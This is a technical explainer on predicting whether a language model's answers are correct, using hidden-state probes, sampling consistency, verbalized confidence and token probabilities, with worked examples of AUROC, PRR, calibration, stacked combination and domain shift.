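# Combining activation probes, sampling consistency and verbalized confidence to predict whether a language model's answer is correct

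## The three signals and how a correctness predictor is scored

A large language model will answer almost any question, and its wrong answers are often as fluent as its right ones. In most uses, nobody has a reference answer to check against. For example, a pharmacist who asks for the target of a drug has to decide whether to act on the reply, look it up or pass the question to a colleague. A correctness predictor is a function that scores how likely each model answer is to be right, which helps the user make this decision.

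Such a score can come from the model, without an outside source. A developer can train a classifier on the model's internal activations, sample several answers and check whether they agree, or ask the model how sure it is. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman et al., 2025) surveys more than thirty methods of this sort and adds a fourth family, which uses the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote. A combined predictor merges two or more signals into one score. It is "stacked" when it learns each signal's weight from labelled answers.

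### Probes on hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of activations for each token, called the hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that uses hidden states or other internal features to predict whether the model's answer is correct.

The standard example is SAPLMA, the probe from Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. For most topics, they took a fact from a table ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made a false version by swapping in a value from another row (34 in place of 1). They fed each sentence to one of two 32-layer models, OPT-6.7b or Llama 2 7B, and recorded the 4,096 activations of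 a single layer at the final token. They then trained a small neural network to separate true sentences from false ones using those activations, without changing the language model.

A probe's accuracy depends considerably on the layer it uses. Azaria and Mitchell tried five layers and tested each probe on a topic excluded from its training. Average accuracy peaked at 71% for OPT-6.7b (layer 20) and 83% for Llama 2 7B (layer 16), compared with 64% and 71% at the last layer. They explain the drop by saying that the last layer mostly serves to predict the next token. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, closely reproduced these results, and had to inspect the original code to find out that the probe uses the last token. Researchers now choose the layer empirically. *LUMOS* (2026), for example, tries each layer and keeps the one that best ranks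 held-out examples.

A probe that can judge sentences supplied by someone else may still do poorly on the model's own answers. Servedio and colleagues object that many of the original false statements are too easy, such as one about a zebra flying, and they found that probes still had difficulty transferring to answers the model had generated itself. More recent probes are therefore trained on the model's own answers. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) had six models answer trivia and multiple-choice questions, labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference, and trained classifiers on activations at the first output token, which makes a score available before the model finishes writing.

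### Agreement among sampled answers

Sampling consistency is how much a model's answers to the same question agree. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and says Paris seven times, Lyon twice and Marseille once. The agreement for Paris is 0.7.

Entropy summarises the whole spread of answers in one number. Each answer's share is multiplied by its natural logarithm, and the sum is taken with a minus sign:

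−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

A nat is simply the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different ones about 2.30.

The difficulty is deciding which replies count as the same answer. If four of the seven replies read "Paris" and three read "It's Paris", counting exact strings gives an entropy of 1.28 nats, and the extra 0.48 reflects wording alone. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy to remove this effect. The method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, as judged by a separate, much smaller model. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand and found that model 92.7% accurate on one dataset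 and 95.5% on another.

Kuhn and colleagues weight each group by the probabilities the model gave to the answers in it. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) added a "discrete" version that uses only each group's share of the samples, as in the Paris calculation. This version needs only the text of the answers, and it performed about as well.

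Agreement is calculated separately for each answer, giving 0.7 for Paris and 0.1 for Marseille, whereas entropy has a single value for the whole question. A user who received "Marseille" would therefore see the same entropy, 0.80 nats, as a user who received "Paris".

### Self-assessment: stated confidence and P(True)

One way to ask a model about its own answer is verbalized confidence, in which the model writes its confidence as a number or in words. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried several forms of the request. In some, the model gave its answer and a probability together, and in others it rated its answer in a second turn. They also let models choose from phrases such as "almost certain", which they converted to probabilities using a survey of 123 people.

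*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True). The prompt repeats the question and the proposed answer, then offers two options, (A) True and (B) False. The score is the probability the model gives to (A) as its next token. A model could give "True" a probability of 0.62 and still write "95%" when asked for its confidence, so the two scores are not interchangeable. Both depend on the prompt. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) notes that the reliability of stated confidence varies strongly with how one asks for it and extracts the reply.

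Some versions of P(True) also use a second signal, sampling. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) improved on short-answer tasks when the prompt also showed five sampled answers to the same question, though this helped less on code and mathematics. Farquhar and colleagues used that variant as a baseline and added up to 20 examples with their correct labels. A result listed under "P(True)" may therefore depend on sampling and some training data.

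### Token probabilities, the cheap fourth signal

A model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and a token-probability score uses these probabilities without a trained probe. The simplest such score is maximum sequence probability (MSP), the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. For example, a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has an MSP of 0.36.

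The product shrinks as an answer gets longer. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, slightly less than the three-token answer, although the model was more certain at almost every step. Many methods therefore average the log-probabilities over the tokens. Kuhn and colleagues describe this as useful in practice but with little theory behind it. The score also depends on how common the wording is. Azaria and Mitchell found that OPT-6.7b gave "Humans don't need water" a probability about 400,000 times that of "H2O is water, which is essential for humans". Their probe scored the first sentence 0.03 and the second 0.90. They still thought sentence probability informative enough to propose feeding it to the probe in future work, though they cautioned that it might be redundant.

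Many published hybrids do something close to this, but with token probabilities instead of sampling. The hybrids in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) combine a probe with MSP and sample no extra answers. The term "hybrid" is also used loosely. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) classifies semantic entropy as a hybrid method because the original version uses both samples and token probabilities.

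### Costs, access and blind spots

| Signal | Extra work per answer | Access needed | Labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | One run of a small classifier | Hidden states | Yes, for training |
| Sampling consistency | Often around ten more answers, plus grouping by meaning | Text; the original semantic entropy also needs token probabilities | No |
| Verbalized confidence | A few more tokens, or one short follow-up | Text | No |
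| P(True) | One short follow-up | Token probabilities | No, though some versions put examples in the prompt |
| Token-probability score | Almost none | Token probabilities | No |

Access to a model often determines which signal to use before accuracy becomes a consideration. Kang and colleagues could run a probe on Llama 3 8B but not on GPT-4o-mini, whose provider does not expose hidden states. They class P(True) as a method that needs only text, which is true if one estimates the probability by asking the model repeatedly. Tian and colleagues did this because token probabilities were unavailable for many closed models, but it takes much more compute than reading the probability directly. For semantic entropy, generating the answers takes the most compute. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples often suffice and that grouping them takes little compute by comparison.

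Each signal also misses some errors. Sampling detects answers that change from one attempt to the next, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. In their example, a model asked about the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of the target protein and sometimes a wrong one. But if a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it in all ten samples, agreement is 1.0, entropy is 0, and the wrong answer looks reliable. Grouping the samples can also make a consistent answer look uncertain. In one case, some samples gave a year and others gave a full date in that year, and the method counted this harmless difference as uncertainty.

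A probe can in principle catch a repeated mistake, because its training labels mark the answer as wrong however often the model gives it. But it relies on the patterns in its training answers holding for new questions. Self-assessment is affected by the model's misconceptions, and Kadavath and colleagues observed that models tend to rate their own samples as plausible. Token probabilities don't reveal a false answer phrased in familiar words. The reason to combine the signals is that an error missed by one may be detected by another.

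### Measuring a predictor

Researchers need reference answers to score a predictor, but not to use it. They run the language model on questions with known answers, mark each reply right or wrong, often with a second language model as judge, and compare these marks with the predictor's scores.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a correctness predictor. Liu and colleagues' best hidden-state classifier for the model Gemma 2 9B correctly judged 78.5% of the model's trivia answers, but a rule that called every answer correct would have reached 73.5%. Most studies therefore report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. If three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

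The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) measures how much the remaining answers improve as the least certain ones are discarded. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) explains it as the predictor's gain over random rejection divided by the gain from a perfect ordering. Random rejection gives 0, perfect rejection gives 1, and a negative value means the predictor discards good answers first. For example, if a model is right 60% of the time, perfect rejection would raise the accuracy of the remaining answers to about 81%, averaged over discard rates from zero to half. A predictor that raises this average to 75% gains 15 of the 21 available percentage points, a PRR of about 0.7.

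The cut-off at half is common but not universal. *ReDAct* (2026) uses it because heavy rejection can inflate the quality of the few answers left. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) notes that PRR also works when answers have graded quality, as in translation or summarisation, whereas AUROC needs a yes-or-no label. AUROC and PRR scores are not directly comparable. In Kang and colleagues' tests on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, the same SAPLMA probe had an AUROC of 0.85 and a PRR of 0.73.

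Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how well the scores work as probabilities. It groups answers by predicted confidence and averages the gap between confidence and actual accuracy. If a predictor gives 90% to a hundred answers and 70 are right, the gap for that group is 0.2. Kadavath and colleagues average absolute gaps, while Tian and colleagues describe squared ones, so figures from different papers are not strictly comparable. A predictor can also have a low ECE without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. For a model that is right half the time, a constant score of 50% has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5.

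When the data change, a probe's scores can become miscalibrated even if they still rank true sentences above false ones fairly well. Azaria and Mitchell tested their probe on 245 sentences generated by OPT-6.7b. The layer-28 probe had an AUROC of 0.76, but its accuracy was only 64% at the usual cut-off of 0.5 because it classified too many sentences as true. Raising the cut-off to about 0.88, which they chose using a separate subset of the sentences, increased accuracy to 71%.

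### Familiar data, related data and different tasks

A test is in-distribution when it uses new questions from the dataset the predictor was trained on. In a near-shift test, the questions come from a different dataset of a similar kind, as when a predictor trained on TriviaQA is tested on factual questions that people typed into Google. In a far-shift test, they come from a different kind of task, as when the same predictor is tested on school mathematics.

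In an early test of far shift, Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. The method resembles a probe, except that they trained the whole model rather than just a small classifier. After training only on TriviaQA, the model's AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions, 0.69 on writing Python functions, 0.62 on the mathematics problems of GSM8K and 0.61 on LAMBADA, a test of completing passages. Adding training data from arithmetic, Python and LAMBADA raised AUROC to 0.88 on Python and 0.85 on LAMBADA. The model's activations evidently held usable information about both tasks that it had not learned to use from trivia alone.

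On simple arithmetic, AUROC instead rose to 0.93 after training on trivia alone, higher than on trivia. A change in AUROC between datasets therefore reflects the difficulty of the new test as well as the quality of the transfer, so a fair comparison tests predictors on the same new data.

The strongest single signal is also hard to predict. Farquhar and colleagues, averaging over 30 pairings of model and task, report an AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for a classifier on the final hidden state, which did worse when its training data came from another dataset. Kang and colleagues found the reverse order on TriviaQA with Llama 3 8B, with 0.85 for the SAPLMA probe and 0.80 for semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues' simple classifier was probably the weaker probe design, since it took the last layer as input and had 400 training examples per dataset. But the order also changed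 within Kang and colleagues' tests. On long biographies, the probe scored 0.65, semantic entropy 0.68 and verbalized confidence 0.70.

A combined predictor should therefore be judged by whether it beats its best component, not just the probe, on data it was not trained on. For example, if a probe's score falls from 0.86 to 0.62 on a new task while semantic entropy's falls from 0.80 to 0.75, a combination that scores 0.70 on that task beats the probe but is still worse than semantic entropy alone.

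## How the signals are combined, and how a combination can fail in a new domain

The simplest way to combine two signals is to average them. An average needs no labels beyond those used to train the probe, but the signals must be on a common scale. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) combined 19 scores, including a probe, several measures of sampling consistency, token-probability scores, P(True) and verbalized confidence. On TriviaQA with Llama 3 8B, the best single score had a PRR of 0.78. Averaging the raw scores gave 0.66, and taking the largest raw score for each answer gave only 0.09, because the methods produce numbers in different ranges.

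Bakman and colleagues then standardised each score by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both estimated from 100 answers. This raised the average's performance to 0.78, equal to that of the best single score. For GPT-4o-mini on TriviaQA, the standardised average reached 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the best single score. On the mathematics problems of GSM8K, however, it did worse than the best single score for both models (0.62 against 0.72 for Llama, and 0.67 against 0.69 for GPT-4o-mini).

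### Learned weights, trees and gates

Logistic regression learns a weight for each signal from labelled answers. For a probe score s₁ and a consistency score s₂, it estimates the probability that the answer is correct as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂))

The weights b₁ and b₂ determine how much each signal counts, and b₀ sets the overall level. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) use this formula with a probe and semantic entropy in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. If the inputs are probabilities, a developer can first convert each one to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), as Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) do in *MULTIHALUDET* to combine six classifiers. Suppose a probe gives an answer a probability of 0.80 and the answer's agreement across samples is 0.70. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.85. With weights of 0.6 and 0.5 and b₀ = −0.2, the combined log-odds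 are 1.06, which is a probability of 0.74.

Combining a few scores requires few labelled answers. With 100 labelled answers and standardised inputs, Bakman and colleagues' linear combination matched or beat the best single score for both models on both datasets, though the gain was at most 0.02.

Tree ensembles are more flexible but need more data. They add up the outputs of many decision trees, each of which sorts answers by a series of cut-offs, so they can learn that high agreement means less when the probe's score is very low. Bakman and colleagues trained a single decision tree on the same 100 answers, and its PRR was 0.43 to 0.47, well below the best single score in every case. Phillips and colleagues replaced logistic regression with a small neural network and found no consistent advantage.

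A developer can also add the scores to the hidden-state features that the probe takes as input. Alvi and colleagues do this with next-token probabilities, which they join to statistics of the hidden states at 32 layers. Among thousands of features, the extra score can easily end up with little weight. For example, a linear probe trained on 4,096 activations and 700 labelled answers can usually fit every training label without the score. Such a predictor is also harder to repair later, because no single weight controls how much the hidden states affect the prediction.

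A gate selects which signal to use for each question. HUQ, which *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025) applies to diagnosis, uses one type of uncertainty for inputs that look unlike the training data and another for familiar inputs near the boundary between two classes. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* tests this kind of gate on language models' answers. A gate is useful in a new domain only if it detects that the domain is new.

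### Why the combiner needs held-out probe scores

To learn the weights, a combiner needs a probe score for every training answer. If the probe was trained on the same answers, its scores will predict correctness better on them than on new ones. Suppose the probe has an AUROC of 0.98 on its own training answers and 0.75 on new ones, while sampling consistency, which involves no training, has 0.80 on both. A combiner fitted to the training answers will put most of its weight on the probe, although consistency is the better signal for new questions.

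Wolpert (1992), in *Stacked Generalization*, proposed the standard remedy, which is to train the combiner on predictions for examples that the underlying models have not seen. Ting and Witten (1999), in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, describe a version with ten parts. Applied to a probe, it works like this:

1. Split the labelled answers into ten parts, keeping all answers to the same question together.
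2. Train a probe on nine parts and use it to score the tenth.
3. Repeat until every answer has a score from a probe that did not train on it.
4. Fit the combiner to these scores, the consistency scores and the labels.
5. Train a final probe on all ten parts, for use on new questions.

Ting and Witten tested the procedure on ten datasets, none of them involving language models, with three types of classifier. On nine datasets, their linear combination made fewer errors than the single classifier chosen by cross-validation, and on the tenth it tied. It also stayed accurate when some of the classifiers were weak. On a vowel-recognition task, the three classifiers had error rates of 2.6%, 22.7% and 51.0%. A majority vote had an error rate of 13.0%, while the stacked combination gave nearly all its weight to the best classifier and had an error rate of 2.5%.

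Alvi and colleagues tested the effect of skipping this step in a detector that uses hidden states and next-token probabilities but not sampling. Removing the held-out stage lowered AUROC by 9 to 11 percentage points, for example from 98.3% to 87.4% on TriviaQA with Mistral 7B. The drop may be a different size in ordinary correctness prediction. Their correct TriviaQA answers were the dataset's reference answers and their wrong ones came from a small model, Gemma 2 2B, so a classifier could score well partly by recognising which source an answer came from.

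Phillips and colleagues fitted their probe and their combiner to the same 700 or so questions per dataset. They acknowledge that this makes the probe look too good, but call the bias mild because they penalised large weights in both. One of their results suggests that it can be serious, even when the training and test questions come from the same dataset. For Ministral 8B on MedicalQA, a set of open-ended medical questions, semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.772, the probe 0.569 and the combination 0.628. A combiner that ignored the probe would have scored 0.772. The test set had only about 150 questions, and the model answered fewer than a quarter correctly, which Phillips and colleagues say makes a probe harder to calibrate. Still, one would expect a combiner fitted to the same answers as the probe to give the probe too much weight.

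### How much two signals can gain

A simple model shows how much a well-fitted combination can gain. Assume that each signal's scores are normally distributed among correct answers and among wrong ones, with the same standard deviation in both, and rescale each signal so that this standard deviation is 1. Let d₁ be the distance between the two averages for the probe, and d₂ the same distance for sampling consistency. Let r be the correlation between the two signals within one class of answers, correct or wrong.

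For a single signal with separation d, take a random correct answer and a random wrong one. The difference between their scores has a mean of d and a variance of 2. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.80 corresponds to d = 1.19.

Now combine the signals with weights w₁ and w₂. The averages for correct and wrong answers are w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ apart, and the spread within each class is √(w₁² + w₂² + 2r·w₁w₂). Dividing the first by the second gives the separation of the combined score:

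d = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂) / √(w₁² + w₂² + 2r·w₁w₂)

This is largest when w₁ is proportional to d₁ − r·d₂ and w₂ to d₂ − r·d₁. Substituting these weights gives

d² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁·d₂) / (1 − r²)

*Evaluating the role of correlation among markers in prediction models* (Sabroso-Lasa, Esteban and colleagues, 2026) builds on work by Su and Liu to derive an equivalent formula for medical tests that combine two blood markers. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) notes that, under these assumptions, the best linear combination also outperforms every nonlinear one, so a more elaborate combiner would not improve the result.

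If two signals each have an AUROC of 0.80 and are uncorrelated among correct answers and among wrong answers, combining them gives an AUROC of about 0.88. If the correlation within each group is 0.5, the combination has 0.83. At 0.9 it has only 0.81, because the two signals are then wrong on nearly the same answers. On TriviaQA, Phillips and colleagues measured correlations of 0.34 to 0.54 between semantic entropy and a probe. They calculated these over correct and wrong answers together, which raises the correlations because both signals differ between the two groups. So 0.5 is probably a high estimate of the correlation within each group for that pair.

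Real scores are not Gaussian. Agreement among ten samples can take only ten values, and Phillips and colleagues found that for Qwen3 4B a large share of answers had a semantic entropy of exactly zero. The probe's risk scores still varied across those answers and were often higher for the wrong ones, so a combination can gain more there than a single correlation would lead one to expect. The formula is best used to predict whether a change will raise or lower the result.

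### The same weights in a new domain

Suppose a developer fits the combination on trivia questions, where the probe and sampling consistency each have an AUROC of 0.80 and r is 0.5. Since the signals are equally strong, the best weights are equal, and the combined score has an AUROC of 0.83. The developer then uses the combination on a new kind of task. Sampling consistency still has an AUROC of 0.80 and r is still 0.5, but the probe's AUROC drops to 0.55 (d₁ = 0.18).

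With the old equal weights, the separation is (0.18 + 1.19)/√3 = 0.79, which is an AUROC of about 0.71. This is much better than the probe alone but well below the 0.80 that consistency would have achieved alone, because the probe makes up half of the score and is now close to noise.

If the developer refits the weights on labelled answers from the new task, the formula gives d² = 1.65 and an AUROC of about 0.82. Both calculations use the same signals, so the difference between 0.82 and 0.71 comes entirely from keeping the old weights.

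The refitted weight on the probe is negative, even though the probe is still slightly better than chance, because the two signals share some of their noise. When both are high for reasons unrelated to correctness, subtracting part of the probe's score removes some of that noise from the consistency score. Sabroso-Lasa and colleagues found the same effect when they combined two markers with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.55. The combination did better when the markers were positively correlated than when they were uncorrelated. Such a gain is fragile because it depends on the exact correlation. If the developer ruled out negative weights, the best choice here would be to drop the probe and stay at 0.80.

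The old weights still work if the probe weakens somewhat. When the signals' correlation is r = 0.5, the equal-weight combination beats consistency alone until the probe's AUROC drops below about 0.73. That threshold would be about 0.64 if the signals were uncorrelated and about 0.79 at r = 0.9, where almost any weakening of the probe would make the combination worse than consistency alone. As the correlation rises, combining the signals helps less on familiar data and fails in a new domain after a smaller drop in the probe's AUROC.

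### Strength, scale and base rate

The worked example changes only how well the probe separates right answers from wrong ones. A new domain can also change the range of a signal's scores or the share of answers the model gets right.

| What changes | Effect on ranking | Effect on calibration |
|---|---|---|
| A signal's strength | The old weights no longer suit the signals | Predictions are usually too confident if the signal weakens |
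| A signal's scale | None for the signal alone; in a combination, its effective weight changes | Probabilities are too high, too low or too extreme |
| The base rate of correct answers | None, if the scores of right and of wrong answers are otherwise unchanged | All log-odds are off by the same amount |

A probe can predict correctness less well in a new domain even though the hidden states still hold the relevant information. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* found that linear probes could still do well when trained and tested on each dataset separately. The relationship between the hidden states and correctness had changed between datasets. Refitting two combination weights cannot restore that relationship, but it can limit the damage by giving the probe less weight.

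A change in one signal's scale barely harms the ranking as long as both signals are good. If the probe's scores become twice as spread out, equal weights have the effect of giving the probe twice the weight, and in the trivia example the combined AUROC hardly moves from 0.83. But if the probe's own AUROC has also fallen to 0.55, the doubled spread lowers the combined AUROC from 0.71 to 0.66. Standardising each signal again on the new domain's questions would correct the spread without any labels.

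Cut-offs are more sensitive to a change of domain. Bakman and colleagues set cut-offs to catch a target share of wrong answers, then measured how far the share caught on TriviaQA differed from that target. For the SAPLMA probe on Llama 3 8B, the average error was 0.05 with cut-offs set on other TriviaQA questions and 0.14 with cut-offs set on GSM8K. The error rose from 0.04 to 0.07 for semantic entropy and from 0.04 to 0.26 for P(True). Because the measure uses only wrong answers, a change in the base rate cannot by itself explain these increases, and the scores of the wrong answers must have shifted between datasets.

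The base rate can also change a lot. Ministral 8B answered 71.5% of Phillips and colleagues' TriviaQA questions correctly but only 23.3% of those in MedicalQA. If nothing else differed between the two datasets, a predictor calibrated on TriviaQA would rank the medical answers just as well, but answers it rated 80% likely to be correct would be correct only about 33% of the time. Lowering b₀ and leaving the other weights alone would correct these probabilities, and it requires only an estimate of the model's accuracy in the new domain.

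Calibrating more carefully on the old data does not solve this. A common method, temperature scaling, adjusts a classifier's confidence with one constant fitted to labelled examples. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) found that it gave image classifiers a low ECE on data like the fitting data, but that ECE rose significantly as the images became more distorted. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests models on satellite and other geographic data, temperature scaling fitted to clean images left ECE under heavy cloud essentially unchanged, at 0.403 versus 0.400 without it. Neither experiment used language models, but the same problem applies to them, because a constant fitted to familiar data contains no information about the shift.

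### Telling real transfer from shared cues

To test whether a combination transfers, a researcher can freeze the probe and the weights and compare three AUROCs on the same new questions: that of the frozen combination, that of its best component, and that of a combination with weights refitted on a separate part of the new data. In the worked example these are 0.71, 0.80 and 0.82. The combination transfers only if the frozen version beats the best component. If only the refitted version does, the signals still complement each other but the weights have not transferred. If the refitted version only matches the best component, the other signal adds nothing on the new task, and its contribution on familiar data probably depended on features of that dataset.

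The held-out procedure protects only against overfitting to particular questions. All ten parts come from one dataset, so the weights still reflect how reliable the probe is on that dataset. Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they combine predictors from several clinical studies. *Tree-Weighting for Multi-Study Ensemble Learners* warns that a predictor often appears more accurate when validated within the study it was trained on than when validated on a different one. *Cross-study Learning* (2020) adds that stacking can overfit when the same studies are used to build the predictors and to choose their weights. For language models, the equivalent precaution is to train the probe on some datasets, fit the weights on another and test on one used in neither step.

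Pooling datasets can make a predictor look better than it is. On a test with equal numbers of Phillips and colleagues' TriviaQA and MedicalQA questions, a predictor that only recognises medical questions and scores them lower would have an AUROC of about 0.74, given Ministral's accuracy on the two datasets. Within either dataset, its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance. AUROC should therefore be computed separately for each dataset.

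The same thing can happen within one dataset if the signals mostly reflect how hard or obscure a question is. A probe and a consistency score could both be high for questions about capital cities and low for questions about minor athletes, but they would lose this advantage on a task where difficulty shows in other ways. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) controls for difficulty by comparing answers to the same question. Early in the model's reasoning, hidden states added little across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but they could still separate two answers to the same question.

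Some combinations cannot pass this test. Semantic entropy has one value per question, and Phillips and colleagues' probe also gives one score per question, because it reads the hidden state just before the model starts to answer. Their combined predictor can estimate how likely the model is to get a question right, but it can't distinguish right answers to that question from wrong ones.

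## Ensembles of sampling consistency, token probabilities and self-assessment

Many developers use a language model through an API that returns text and sometimes token probabilities but no hidden states, so they cannot train a probe. They can still combine the other signals. The simplest combinations use weights fixed in advance, so they need no labelled answers.

### BSDetector: agreement plus self-reflection

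Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, average sampling consistency with a form of verbalized confidence. Their method, BSDetector, needs only text. The model first answers the question as usual. It then answers five more times, with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. The similarity between the original answer and new answer i is

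oᵢ = 0.8·sᵢ + 0.2·rᵢ

Here sᵢ is a separate, much smaller model's estimate of the probability that the two answers do not contradict each other, and rᵢ is 1 if the answers match exactly and 0 otherwise. Chen and Mueller added the exact-match term because the smaller model can be unreliable on one-word answers. The observed consistency, O, is the average of the five similarities.

For the self-reflection score, S, the model sees the question and its own answer and chooses between "correct", "incorrect" and "not sure", which count as 1, 0 and 0.5. A follow-up question asks whether it is really sure, and S is the average of the two replies. Chen and Mueller use multiple choice because models asked for a number from 0 to 100 tended to give more than 90 every time. The final confidence is

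C = 0.7·O + 0.3·S

Suppose a model answers 42 to an arithmetic problem. Three of the five new answers are also 42, so each has a similarity of 1. The other two are different numbers with sᵢ = 0.1, so each has a similarity of 0.08. O is then 0.63. If the model first replies "correct" and then "not sure", S is 0.75 and C is 0.67.

Chen and Mueller used the same weights for two OpenAI models and four datasets: TriviaQA, the school mathematics sets GSM8K and SVAMP, and the multiple-choice commonsense set CSQA. BSDetector had a higher AUROC than every baseline in all eight cases. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

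| Dataset | Plain sampling | Self-reflection | BSDetector | BSDetector without step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.660 | 0.831 | 0.951 | 0.837 |
| SVAMP | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.927 | 0.882 |
| CSQA | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.769 | 0.665 |
| TriviaQA | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.817 | 0.792 |

These gains do not all come from combining signals. The plain-sampling baseline lacks the step-by-step prompt and the exact-match term, so it is weaker than the consistency score inside BSDetector. On GSM8K, BSDetector without the step-by-step prompt scores only slightly higher than self-reflection alone (0.837 against 0.831). Chen and Mueller credit the prompt with producing more varied answers, but it probably also makes them more accurate, since step-by-step reasoning generally helps with arithmetic. GPT-3.5 Turbo got only 47% of the GSM8K problems right without it, so BSDetector may have been comparing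 the original answers with more accurate ones.

On TriviaQA, combining the signals clearly helps. Without the step-by-step prompt, BSDetector still scores 0.10 higher than either baseline. The exact-match term accounts for little of that gain, since removing it from the full method lowers the score by only 0.02.

A method with fixed weights still depends on its data, because the designer has to choose how to measure similarity. When Chen and Mueller replaced their measure with simple word overlap, AUROC rose from 0.769 to 0.857 on CSQA but fell from 0.817 to 0.650 on TriviaQA, so a developer who chose between the two using commonsense questions would have picked the worse measure for trivia.

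### CoCoA: multiplying the uncertainties

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, combine token probabilities with sampling consistency and use no self-assessment. They multiply two measures of uncertainty:

u = −ln p(y) × (1/M) Σ (1 − g(y, yᵢ))

The first factor is the negative logarithm of the answer's MSP. The second is the average dissimilarity between the answer y and M sampled answers yᵢ, where a small model computes a similarity g between 0 and 1. Other versions replace the first factor with a length-adjusted token-probability score or with the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions.

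Multiplying the two measures avoids the scale problem of averaging raw scores, because doubling one measure for every answer doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. If a long answer has −ln p = 12 and a dissimilarity of 0.05, and a short one has −ln p = 2 and a dissimilarity of 0.6, the sums are 12.05 and 2.6. Adding therefore makes the long answer look far less certain, almost entirely because of its length. The products are 0.6 and 1.2, so multiplying makes the short answer look less certain. Vashurin and colleagues found that the sum did worse than the product.

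The product still has fixed weights, since its logarithm is the equally weighted sum of the two factors' logarithms. Like sampling, it also fails to detect a misconception that the model repeats in every sample, because u is then close to 0 regardless of the token probabilities.

Vashurin and colleagues tested CoCoA on question answering, translation and summarisation with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For Llama 3.1 8B, when the model always chose the most likely next token, multiplying MSP by dissimilarity raised the average PRR from 0.41 to 0.45 on question answering, from 0.40 to 0.52 on translation and from 0.33 to 0.38 on summarisation. Across all models, tasks, versions of CoCoA and two ways of choosing the answer to evaluate, CoCoA beat its token-probability component in 53 of 54 comparisons. Dissimilarity alone was more competitive, beating CoCoA in a few cases by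 small margins. Vashurin and colleagues warn that a general measure of similarity can miss small differences in reasoning that change the result of a mathematics problem.

### Tuning the weights on labelled answers

A developer who has some labelled answers can use them to tune the weights. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) uses a weighted average of consistency scores, token-probability scores and the judgements of language models asked whether the answer is correct. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and an optimiser searches for the weights that give the highest AUROC on the labelled answers. Because the optimiser can put all the weight on one score, the tuned average should do at least as well as the best single score on those answers, but it may do worse on new ones.

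An early version of the paper shows how small the advantage can be. Bouchard and Chauhan took 1,000 questions from each of six datasets, sampled 15 extra answers to each question, and tested the weights on answers held out from tuning. For answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro, the tuned average ranked first or second by AUROC on four of the six datasets. They also reported F1, which requires a cut-off for accepting answers and balances the share of accepted answers that are right against the share of right answers that are accepted. The tuned average had a higher F1 than the best single score on one dataset (0.62 against 0.58 on GSM8K), the same F1 on two and a lower F1 on three. The largest loss was on PopQA, a set of factual questions (0.49 against 0.53).

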